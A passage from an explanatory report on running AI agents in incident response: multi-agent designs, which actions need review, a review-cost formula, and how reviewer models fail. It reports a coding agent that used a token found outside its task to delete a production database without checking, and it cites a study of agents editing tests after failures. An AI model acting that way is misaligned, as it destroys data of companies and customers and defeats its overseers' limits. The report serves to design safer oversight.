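Without the procedures, the group did slightly worse than the single agent, so separate roles alone didn't help. With the procedures, the roles do seem to help, because removing any one of these three helpers lowered performance by about 20 points. That drop may overstate their value, because a system designed around a judge can fail for a trivial reason when the judge is removed. Without the judge, runs averaged 20 steps, the maximum the researchers allowed, which suggests that the main agent often failed to stop on its own.

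Pei and colleagues didn't test a single agent with the same procedures, which would have settled the question. They also didn't equalise the effort. With GPT-4-Turbo, the group took 15.1 steps on average and the single agent 10.8, and one step of the group can involve several agents. Still, the results suggest that a company with good procedures should try giving them to one agent before it builds a team. Google's experience with playbooks for its engineers also supports this.

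*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports a much larger gap, with 100% of the group's recommendations counted as "actionable", against 1.7% of the single agent's. Each design ran 116 times on the same incident, in which version 2.4.0 of a login service fails and the right repair is to return to version 2.3.0. Both designs used TinyLlama, a model with only about a billion parameters. The single agent answered one prompt that asked for a diagnosis, a repair and an assessment of the risks, while the group used a separate model call for each. Neither design could query a system, and Drammeh didn't match their token budgets.

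The score for each answer was

$$Q = 0.4\,V + 0.3\,S + 0.3\,R,$$

where $V$ is the share of feasible actions, $S$ measures how specific they are and $R$ how closely they match the right answer. An answer counted as actionable if $Q$ exceeded 0.5. Every answer in both designs got full marks for feasibility, so every answer started at 0.4. A program awarded the rest by looking for details such as version numbers and command names, and by counting words shared with a reference answer that includes "v2.3.0".

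This measure favours the group. The group is prompted for version numbers in its planning step, while the single agent is prompted only for specific commands. In the prompts Drammeh prints, the number 2.3.0 appears only in the group's. No engineers rated the answers, though they might well prefer the group's.

All 116 of the group's answers also received the same score, 0.692, even at a setting that normally makes a model's wording vary. Drammeh regards this as evidence of reliability, but it could also mean that the scoring is too coarse to detect differences. At most, the trials suggest that a very small model performs better on three short questions than on one long one.

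### Paying for more tokens

A group of agents can also help by letting a company spend more on a problem. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the research feature of its assistant, Claude, in which a lead agent sends out other agents to search at the same time. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, a group with Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research tests.

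This comparison does not appear to give the single agent and the group the same token budget. *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* reports Anthropic's estimate that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a group about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

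On an equal budget, Kim and colleagues found almost no benefit from a supervisor on BrowseComp-Plus, another web research test. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that much of Anthropic's gain came from the extra tokens, and that the group was a practical way to use them. A single agent can't always use a larger budget well, because everything it reads has to fit in one context.

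In operations, one log search can return far more than 4,800 tokens, so an equal-budget test as small as Kim and colleagues' is weak evidence of how much it helps to have specialists read logs in fresh contexts. During an outage, a company may also be glad to pay for four times the tokens if it gets an answer sooner. A fair comparison would then give the single agent the larger budget too.

Whether the answer does come sooner depends on the task. Suppose the three checks in the payment incident take three, four and five minutes. One agent doing them in turn needs 12 minutes. A group needs

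$$b + \max(3, 4, 5) + m,$$

where $b$ is the time to write the briefs and $m$ the time to reconcile the answers. If each takes a minute, the total is seven minutes. If every check depended on the previous answer, the group would need the full 12 minutes plus the time for the handovers. A single agent that can send several queries at once gets some of the same saving without any briefs.

Coordination also grows quickly with the size of the group. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a supervised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. Their fitted curve for the number of turns with $n$ agents is

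$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724},$$

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. The curve rests on a few averages, so the figure for six is a rough extrapolation. Some of the turns run in parallel, so they don't translate directly into minutes.

### The dispute over splitting context

The best-known objection to dividing work among agents comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) bases it on two principles, which *Context Engineering (2025)* gives in full. The first is that agents should share the whole record of their work, not just individual messages. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, so agents that can't see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones.

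*Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* describes Cognition's example of two agents that each built part of a clone of the game Flappy Bird. Neither agent saw the other's work, and the parts didn't fit together. Giving both agents the full task didn't solve the problem, because a task description can't settle choices that come up only during the work.

The same thing could happen in the payment incident if two specialists were both allowed to make repairs. One concludes that the release is faulty and begins rolling it back. The other concludes that the service is short of capacity and starts extra servers running the same release. Each action makes sense given what that agent knows, but the second agent is spreading the version that the first is trying to remove.

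Giving every specialist the whole record would prevent this, but it would also fill their contexts, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to delegate.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, replied that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. According to Plushcap's summary, LangChain argues that reading is easier to split among agents than writing. Anthropic's system mostly reads, while Cognition's agents write code. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* also describes Anthropic's design as less effective for tightly connected work such as coding.

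This distinction suits operations well because two queries can't undo each other, and if their findings conflict, the supervisor can have both run again. Reading can still involve hidden decisions. One specialist may report times in UTC and another in local time, which could make a release seem to come after the failure it caused. Evidence can also change if one agent makes a repair while another is still investigating. The brief can specify the time zone, and the supervisor can hold back repairs until the specialists finish investigating.

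Dividing the work does not always help, even when a task is mostly reading. BrowseComp-Plus is mostly reading, and a supervisor barely helped there. The finance questions also had parts that specialists could investigate without waiting for each other, and that seems to matter more than the reading.

Cognition has since softened its position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) writes that parallel agents often made conflicting choices when he wrote his first article, but that a lot has changed. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents · How Founders Use AI*, a short guide for founders, his new rule allows extra agents to research or review as long as only one writes. STRATUS and human incident teams already follow that rule.

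### Deciding whether to divide the work

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with one agent. It describes teams that set up separate agents for planning, execution, review and iteration, then lost context at every handover and used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. An operations team can sensibly start with one agent that has the company's procedures, good tools and a generous budget. The team can then test it on past incidents and use its failures to see where a specialist might help.

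One test for separable subtasks is whether the supervisor can write all the briefs before any answers arrive. In the payment incident, it could do this for the first three briefs but not for the later comparison of source code. The supervisor might still give that comparison to a specialist to keep thousands of lines of code out of its own context, but it could not run the comparison in parallel with the first three subtasks.

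Using separate agents can be justified because each can have different permissions, even if they diagnose problems no better than a single agent. None of these comparisons measured how much harm separating permissions prevents, so a single agent scoring as well isn't enough reason to reject separate agents.

Independent evidence is another good reason, provided the specialists really do draw on different sources.

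Work in which each step depends on the full history should stay with one agent. During the rollback, the decision to continue to the third payment server depends on how the first two behaved, whether their queues drained and whether the remaining servers could handle the load in the meantime. An agent that receives only the instruction "roll back server three" does not have this information.

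## Which actions need review before they run

An agent handling the payment incident might run dozens of queries and make only two or three changes. Reviewing every step would slow the repair and prevent little harm, because most steps only read data and some changes are fairly safe. But a few changes could do more damage than the incident, and designers need to identify those before an agent can run them.

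### What makes an action high-stakes

Irreversible actions are the most obvious danger. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full. The agent, or the person it acts for, must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider must have seen or acted on the change, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

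| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1: restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2: compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials and availability also belong here | Ask each time |
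| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An undo command isn't enough to put an action in class R1. In all eight cases where someone else had edited a file after Waghmare and Sufi saved a copy, restoring the copy erased those edits. Likewise, restoring last night's copy of the payment database would remove today's payments. Some undo options also expire. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores how well an agent can undo each action and blocks actions with low scores. If an action can be undone only for a limited time or in a certain state, it keeps its score until the time runs out or the state changes, and then the score drops to zero.

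The risk also grows with an action's blast radius, which is the set of services, machines and customers it could harm. Restarting one of the eight payment servers puts an eighth of the service's capacity at risk for a minute or so. Changing a firewall rule that every service depends on could cut them all off at once.

Some mistakes show up late or not at all. Suppose that on a Tuesday, as part of a repair, an agent removes a firewall rule that only the Sunday billing job uses. Every health check still passes, so the repair looks successful and nobody undoes it. By the time the billing job fails on Sunday, a 48-hour undo window has closed.

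The agent may also be unsure of its target. Companies often give the test and production copies of a resource the same name, and the same command deletes either one. An agent may not notice its own uncertainty, so asking how confident it is doesn't help much. It is more useful to check whether the agent has queried the system to confirm which copy it will change.

### Ten actions compared

The table rates ten common actions on these properties, ordered roughly from least to most dangerous. The ratings are judgements for an ordinary service like the payment service. A replica is one of several identical servers. A failover switches from the main database to a standby copy. A volume is a cloud disk that keeps its data when the server using it restarts.

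| Action | Can it be reversed? | Blast radius | When a mistake shows | Doubt about the target | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Nothing to reverse | None, if the contents stay inside the company | When the findings make no sense | Wrong service or time | No |
| Restart one replica | The server returns, but the contents of its memory don't | One server | Within minutes | Wrong server | No |
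| Scale out (add servers) | Yes, by removing them | Small, unless they overload a shared database | Within minutes; the bill comes later | Wrong release on the new servers | No, up to a set number |
| Roll back a release | Usually, by releasing it again | One service and those that call it | Usually within minutes | Wrong earlier version | If the release changed how data is stored |
| Silence an alert | Yes | Whatever the alert was watching | At the next failure | The alert may cover other services | Yes, unless it soon switches back on |
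| Change a firewall rule | Yes, if someone saved the old rule and the agent can still connect | Every service behind the rule | Possibly after days | Overlapping rules | Yes |
| Rotate (replace) a credential | Not if the old one is gone | Every program that uses it | When each program next logs in | Programs nobody knew were using it | Yes |
| Fail over a database | With difficulty; recent records may be lost | Every service that uses the database | Within minutes, or later for missing records | The standby may be out of date | Yes |
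| Email customers about the outage | No | Everyone on the list | When customers reply | Wrong list | Yes |
| Delete a volume | Only if a copy survives elsewhere | Everything that needs the data | At once, or when someone next needs the data | Test or production | Yes |

An action's risk can change with the circumstances. Restarting one of eight replicas is usually harmless, but it takes the service offline if the other seven have already failed. A rollback becomes much riskier if the new release has been writing payment records in a format that the old version can't read.

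*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system needs a person's approval for "always" actions, such as uploading a file, and runs "never" actions, such as scrolling a page, automatically. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides case by case whether a person needs to approve.

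### A rule for when review pays

Deciding how much delay to accept to avoid a small chance of a large loss requires estimates of both, not just these ratings. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is harmful and $L$ the loss if it is. Review catches a share $c$ of harmful actions and takes $t$ minutes, during which the outage costs $D$ dollars a minute. It also wrongly stops a share $f$ of good actions, which costs $W$ each time.

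Without review, the expected loss is $pL$. With review, the harmful actions that slip through still cost $p(1-c)L$ on average. Every action also has to wait, which costs $Dt$, and wrongly stopping good actions adds $(1-p)fW$. Review therefore pays when

$$p(1-c)L + Dt + (1-p)fW < pL,$$

which simplifies to

$$pcL > Dt + (1-p)fW.$$

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs.

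In both of the following invented cases, review catches 60% of harmful actions and takes half a minute, the outage costs $500 a minute, and review wrongly stops one good action in ten at a cost of $2,500.

| | Restart one replica | Delete a volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, $p$ | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Loss if harmful, $L$ | $200 | $2 million |
| **Benefit of review, $pcL$** | **$6** | **$24,000** |
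| Cost of the delay, $Dt$ | $250 | $250 |
| Cost of wrong stops, $(1-p)fW$ | $237.50 | $245 |
| **Total cost of review** | **about $488** | **$495** |

The restart is more likely to go wrong than the deletion, but reviewing it costs about 80 times what it saves. Even if the restart were certain to do harm, review would save only $120, which is less than the cost of the delay. Reviewing the deletion saves nearly 50 times what it costs, and would still save more than it costs if it took 45 minutes.

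Review costs almost the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the loss. With a 5% chance of harm, review is worth its cost when the loss exceeds about $16,000. A team could use a threshold like this to decide in advance which actions need review, instead of doing the calculation during an incident.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows $p$ for a rare mistake. For the volume deletion this may not matter much, because review is worthwhile if more than about one deletion in 2,400 is harmful. A team would struggle to show that its agent is safer than that. Even after 1,000 harmless deletions in a row, a harm rate of 3 in 1,000 would be plausible. The team would need about 7,200 in a row to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 2,400. The chance of harm also changes with the circumstances, so a good record on routine clean-ups is weak evidence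 of what the agent will do when it hits an unexpected error.

Losses can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare cases account for most of the total. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful deletions cost $20,000 and the other costs $198 million. The average is about $2 million, so review is easily worth its $495 cost. But a team that has seen only ordinary cases would put $20,000 into the formula, get a benefit of $240, and conclude that review isn't worth it. Even the true average may understate the danger, because a company that goes bankrupt can't recover the loss through savings on later incidents.

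Some kinds of harm can't be measured in money. Losing access to patient records at a hospital can endanger patients' health, and a refund can't undo a leak of private messages. The people harmed may also be customers who had no say in how much risk the company took.

The calculation treats each action separately, but harm can build up across several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows this with office agents that read documents, change sharing permissions and send messages. Each step may be allowed even if the combined result is not. The paper argues that people should be asked to approve consequences, not individual calls. In operations, restarting one payment server doesn't need review, but an agent that restarts all eight within a minute causes an outage, even though each restart passed the test. The review, or a fixed limit, has to cover what the agent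 has already done as well as its next action.

Finally, $c$ may be lowest for the worst mistakes. If a misleading name led the agent to think it was deleting a test volume, a reviewer that sees only that name will probably think so too.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent worked alone, with no supervisor or specialist agents, so the case is not evidence for or against multi-agent systems. It does show what can happen when an agent runs a destructive action without review.

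Much of what is known comes from the founder, Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a little over 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether the data could be recovered. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's test environment, staging, when it found a credential that didn't match. On its own initiative, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

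To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to Railway's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to send a single "volumeDelete" call. The call ran without a confirmation step, and the deletion took nine seconds.

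The volume held production data. Aquino (2026) interviewed Crane for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* and reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. Crane says Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

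When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what led to the command. The case does show that a written rule against destructive commands did not prevent one.

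Railway confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes on the company's behalf that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's programming interface accepted the call, as it would from any program with a valid token, and deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. A Railway employee explained the same difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about another customer's volume, deleted on 13 April. The credential mismatch, the nine seconds and the agent's written explanation come from Crane's account.

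The two sides disagree about the token and the backups. Crane says every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab says customers could already create tokens limited to one project or environment. He concedes that the process didn't make it obvious which kind to choose, and that this token had the broadest access possible. He also says the deletion spread to the backups in a way that made them look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

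On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data again. Railway also changed its API so that every deletion is now a soft delete, which keeps the data recoverable for 48 hours. It also delays the deletion of backups.

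The deletion was unsafe even though the data was recovered. PocketOS couldn't restore the data on its own, and for more than a day Railway couldn't tell it whether recovery was possible. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion turned out to be hard to recover from rather than irreversible, but in either case a person would have had to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

Review would have had little downside, because the agent was working on a routine task and no outage was under way, so $D$ was close to zero. A person who saw that the volume held live data would almost certainly have refused. But the review would have needed to cover the route the agent took. Abdelwahab says that Railway already had several protections, but the agent bypassed them by calling an older part of the interface directly. A review step built into Cursor's or Railway's usual tools might have missed the call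 for the same reason. Crane concludes that the provider's own systems must enforce confirmation, because instructions to a model are only advice.

Others thought the main failure was the agent's access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, and that he replied that it had found the access itself. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, calls the deletion an access-control failure. A narrower token would have prevented it without any review. But some agents need to delete volumes for their work, and a token that allows this also allows mistaken deletions.

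The soft delete also reduces the benefit of review. Suppose restoring a wrongly deleted volume now means an hour's outage, which costs $30,000 instead of $2 million. The benefit of review then falls from $24,000 to $360, less than the $495 it costs. Making an action reversible can therefore reduce losses more than reviewing it, if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours.

Later cases suggest that better models have not removed the problem. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5, a newer model, mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. This time, only part of the data could be recovered from backups.

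### Review during an outage

The main objection to review is that it delays repairs when delay is most expensive. If an outage costs $500 a minute, a reviewer that takes half a minute adds $250, and an engineer who takes ten minutes adds $5,000. Wrongly rejecting a repair prolongs the outage further. Google's practice of stopping the harm before looking for the cause seems to favour letting the agent act without review.

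Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports the common view that only a small class of actions needs review. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions its customers' agents took through its API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. On a risk scale from 1 to 10, automated system health checks averaged 1.1, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6.

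The 0.8% isn't a good estimate for operations. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file many times, and Anthropic couldn't see how individual calls combined into longer tasks. Irreversibility is also only one reason for review. A database failover, for example, may be reversible but still bring down every service that depends on it.

The irreversible share is much higher when counting available tools instead of actual calls. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register of 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 21.5% of them irreversible and 62.1% harmless. The two results are compatible because agents can call harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones. They also suggest that a system can review calls to a fifth of its tools and still let most of an agent's actions run without delay.

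In the payment incident, the agent can run the queries and the restart without review. Whether the rollback needs review depends on how much damage it could do. If a bad rollback would prolong the outage by 20 minutes, the loss is $10,000. With a 5% chance of harm and the other figures as before, review is worth $300 and costs $488, so the agent should roll back without it. If the old version could corrupt payment records and cause $100,000 of damage, review is worth $3,000, so the agent should wait the half-minute for it. Developers can record whether each release changes the data format when they deploy it, so that nobody has to work this out during an outage.

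Many current products don't make such distinctions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of the 15 production systems it covers pause to ask a person about every command or every external call. People tend to switch such questions off. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't necessarily stopped paying attention. But an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

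A team that narrows its list of reviewed actions should expect to miss more harmful ones. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval policies to recorded runs of agents, including 29 in which hidden instructions from an attacker had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval for only the most severe actions would have produced 1,087 requests across 1,209 harmless runs and caught 9 of the 29 attacks. Requiring it for every write action would have produced 1,895 requests and caught 18. The runs came from general tests of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the numbers don't apply directly to operations.

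Deciding which actions belong on the list is also hard. Many tools come with labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their five classes, the result differed from their own register for 118 of 481 tools. When Sufi later re-rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, he agreed with the register on only 75 and rated 67 of the others as more dangerous. Given this much disagreement, it seems sensible that their rule has the software treat any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible until someone has classified it.

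## How reflection before execution works, and how many errors it catches

When an agent proposes an action that needs review, another call to a language model is often the quickest way to review it. The value of that review depends on the model's instructions and on what it can look up. A good procedure makes the model check the proposal against the live system, while a prompt such as "are you sure?" gives it nothing new to consider.

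### The steps of a review

A review before execution can follow six steps:

1. Freeze the proposed action. The software records the exact command, its target and the evidence for it, and holds the command back.
2. Restate the goal, the target and the expected effect, including a measurement that would show whether the action had worked.
3. Query the live system to confirm that this is the right target and that the action's preconditions hold.
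4. Look for evidence against the diagnosis, by working out what else should be true if it is right and checking whether it is.
5. Look for a safer action that would achieve the same goal.
6. Approve, revise, reject or escalate. A revised action goes back to step 1. If two or three rounds bring no approval, hand the decision to a person.

If the agent doesn't specify the exact command before review, the reviewer might approve "restart the payment servers" and the agent might fill in the list of servers afterwards, so nobody would have reviewed the command that ran. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, ties each verdict to an exact version of the work, the checker and the environment. Work that fails goes back for correction and returns under a new identity, so no earlier verdict applies to it. In operations, an approval should also expire after a few minutes, because the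 system may change after the review.

The limit on rounds stops two models from exchanging objections while the outage continues. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) tested a reviewer that examined tool calls before they ran. The reviewer repeatedly flagged calls for having no results, even though they hadn't run yet, which caused needless rounds in 23% of cases. An explicit instruction cut that to 8%.

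When the rounds run out, the system should not automatically run the latest version. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, gave a coding agent up to six attempts at each problem. After some failed attempts, they sent it a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. Compared with a neutral message, this raised detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the result gives some reason to distrust an agent's last attempt.

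### Turning a restart into a rollback

Suppose the supervisor in the payment incident acts hastily. It has data showing that memory use has been climbing since 13:05 on the six servers with the new release, and at 14:25 it proposes restarting all six to clear their memory. Restarting that many servers at once needs review.

The reviewer first restates the proposal. The goal is to bring payment calls on six named servers back to normal speed and keep them there. Garbage collection is expected to fall from 45% of processor time to about 3% and stay low. The supervisor had mentioned only emptying the memory, so the restatement shows that the supervisor hadn't addressed whether the improvement would last.

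The queries then show that all six servers are running the new release and that no other repair is under way. But a precondition fails because the plan restarts four servers at once, and the other two can't carry the whole load. The reviewer could fix this by changing the plan to restart one server at a time.

The reviewer finds a bigger problem when it searches for counter-evidence. If a restart were enough, memory use should stay low after one. One of the six servers ran out of memory at 13:50 and restarted by itself, and its memory use has been climbing since then at the same rate as before. Restarting the servers would therefore delay the problem by about an hour.

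A rollback would achieve the same goal, and the effect would last longer. The reviewer confirms that the previous version is still available, that it is healthy on the two servers that never changed, and that the new release did not alter how the service stores payments. It returns the verdict "revise" with these findings.

The supervisor then proposes rolling back one server at a time, checking memory and queue length after each. This is a new action, so the software freezes it and the review starts again. The second round finds no problems, and the action is approved.

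The difference between the six servers and the other two was enough to justify the rollback, so the reviewer didn't need to know about the overgrown cache, and the search for the bug could wait. If the release had changed how the service stores payments, the right verdict would have been to escalate, perhaps while restarting the servers one at a time to keep the service running until an engineer decided.

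### Why new evidence helps more than rereading

The original proposal was coherent, since the memory was full and a restart empties it. A reviewer that only reread the proposal would probably have approved it. But the proposal didn't include the deciding fact, which was how much memory the server that had already restarted was using.

Researchers studying self-correction have repeatedly run into this limit. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) traces the experimental work back to two methods from 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, then criticises and revises it in a loop. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes down what went wrong in one attempt and uses the note in the next. Results from both suggested that a model could improve its work without further training.

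They differ in where the criticism comes from. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents themselves reliable, describes Reflexion as using outside feedback, such as whether the attempt succeeded, as well as the model's own judgement. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models without such feedback often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse.

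Newer findings are broadly similar. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reviews studies up to this year and concludes that self-correction remains limited without outside feedback. It cites a 2026 paper by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were more fundamental. So a more capable agent is not necessarily better at reviewing its own work.

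Part of the problem is that models don't look for mistakes in their own text. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserts errors into a model's own output and compares how often the model corrects them with how often it corrects errors from outside. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot, and measured it at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Making the model produce a correction word such as "wait" shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. So the models often could have found these errors but didn't, which is a reason to tell a reviewer to look for faults instead of asking it whether the work is satisfactory.

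These are old models, and the remedy works only for errors that the model knows enough to recognise. For many errors in operations, it doesn't know enough. For example, rereading would not have exposed the PocketOS agent's wrong guess about its volume, but one query to the cloud provider could have.

Agents seem to respond well to specific warnings. *StateMirror* (2026) describes software that checks a coding agent's tool calls for claims that don't match the actual state of the project. In tests, agents that received a warning before execution repaired 95 of 100 faulty calls. In live runs, the first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases. These figures cover only faults the software had already found, so they don't measure how many it misses.

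A record of what happened can mislead a reviewer too. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studies failures in which other software changes a call between the agent and the tool. The log shows the call and the result but not what each component in between received, so a reader blames the agent. Model judges assigning blame from such logs reached a kappa of at most 0.04, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A protocol designed to check what the components received reached 0.77.

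Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem of false assumptions if they all read the same material. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that such reviewers may examine the work more thoroughly but bring no new evidence that its assumptions are true. If a company's map of its services wrongly shows that nothing depends on a firewall rule, ten reviewers who rely on that map may all agree to delete the rule. If a billing job uses the rule and last ran on Sunday, a query for recent traffic through the rule could reveal the error, provided it covers that day.

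A good investigation will already have looked for counter-evidence, as AWS's agent does. Looking again during the review is still useful because a specific action implies specific predictions. For example, what happens to memory after a restart only becomes relevant once someone proposes a restart.

### Four kinds of model reviewer

Designers also have to choose which model does the reviewing and what it sees.

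| Reviewer | What it does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Criticises its proposal in the same context | Knows the whole investigation | Has its own argument in front of it |
| The same model in a fresh context | Receives the proposal and the evidence, without the agent's reasoning | Less attached to the diagnosis | Has the same gaps in its knowledge |
| A different model | Does the same work on a model with different training | Makes some different mistakes | May be weaker, and many mistakes still overlap |
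| Several reviewers | Vote, or let any one of them block the action | Catch more if their mistakes differ | Slower, and agreement looks more convincing than it is |

Giving the reviewer a fresh context helps because models are more lenient towards work that appears to be their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compared models' judgements of the same action with and without signs that they had produced it, and found that this leniency was greatest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. This suggests presenting every proposal to the reviewer as somebody else's. A reviewer with a fresh context also needs a complete brief, as a specialist does, including the alternatives already ruled out.

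A related worry is that models prefer their own answers to those of other models. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, including two Qwen models whose answers were the weakest in the group.

Some of this apparent favouritism reflects a lack of ability. A model that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it, which looks like bias when that answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, this removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a clear preference remained in most of the 11 models. In operations, a reviewer's ability on the task therefore matters as well as its independence,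 because switching to a different but weaker model may remove a bias but make the reviewer less able to judge the work.

A reviewer that runs on a different model can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, shared an underlying design, or were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve. A reviewer from another developer should therefore help somewhat, but the most capable pairs may share more of their mistakes than weaker pairs do.

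The overlap in errors extends to specialised decision models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares these with language models at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to watch for the literal reading its maker had warned about. The results don't show whether this is due to shared training, unstated scoring conventions or disagreement among the human raters. If the written criteria are at fault, changing the model won't prevent these errors.

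### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

A correlated error is a mistake that two agents tend to make on the same cases. If a share $h$ of an agent's proposals is harmful and a reviewer misses a share $m$ of those, the share of all proposals that are harmful and still pass is

$$h \times m.$$

Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are harmful. A reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the agent's misses 20% of the harmful ones, so it approves harmful actions in 2% of all proposals. Another reviewer misses 70% because it tends to rely on the same false assumptions as the agent. It approves harmful actions in 7% of all proposals, even though it may catch 80% of other agents' errors on a public test.

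| Reviewers | Calculation | Harmful proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One independent reviewer that misses 20% | 10% × 0.2 | 2% |
| One that misses 70% of this agent's errors | 10% × 0.7 | 7% |
| The second reviewer and an exact copy of it | 10% × 0.7 × 1 | 7% |
| The second reviewer and the independent one | 10% × 0.7 × 0.2 | 1.4% |

The copy changes nothing because it misses the same cases as the original. In practice, two runs of one model vary a little, so a second run might catch a few more.

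Most pairs fall somewhere between a copy and a stranger. If two reviewers each miss a share $m$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss the same harmful proposal with probability

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful proposals, 4% get past both when their errors are uncorrelated, and 20% when their errors are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.21, about 7.4% get past both, nearly twice what multiplying the two miss rates predicts.

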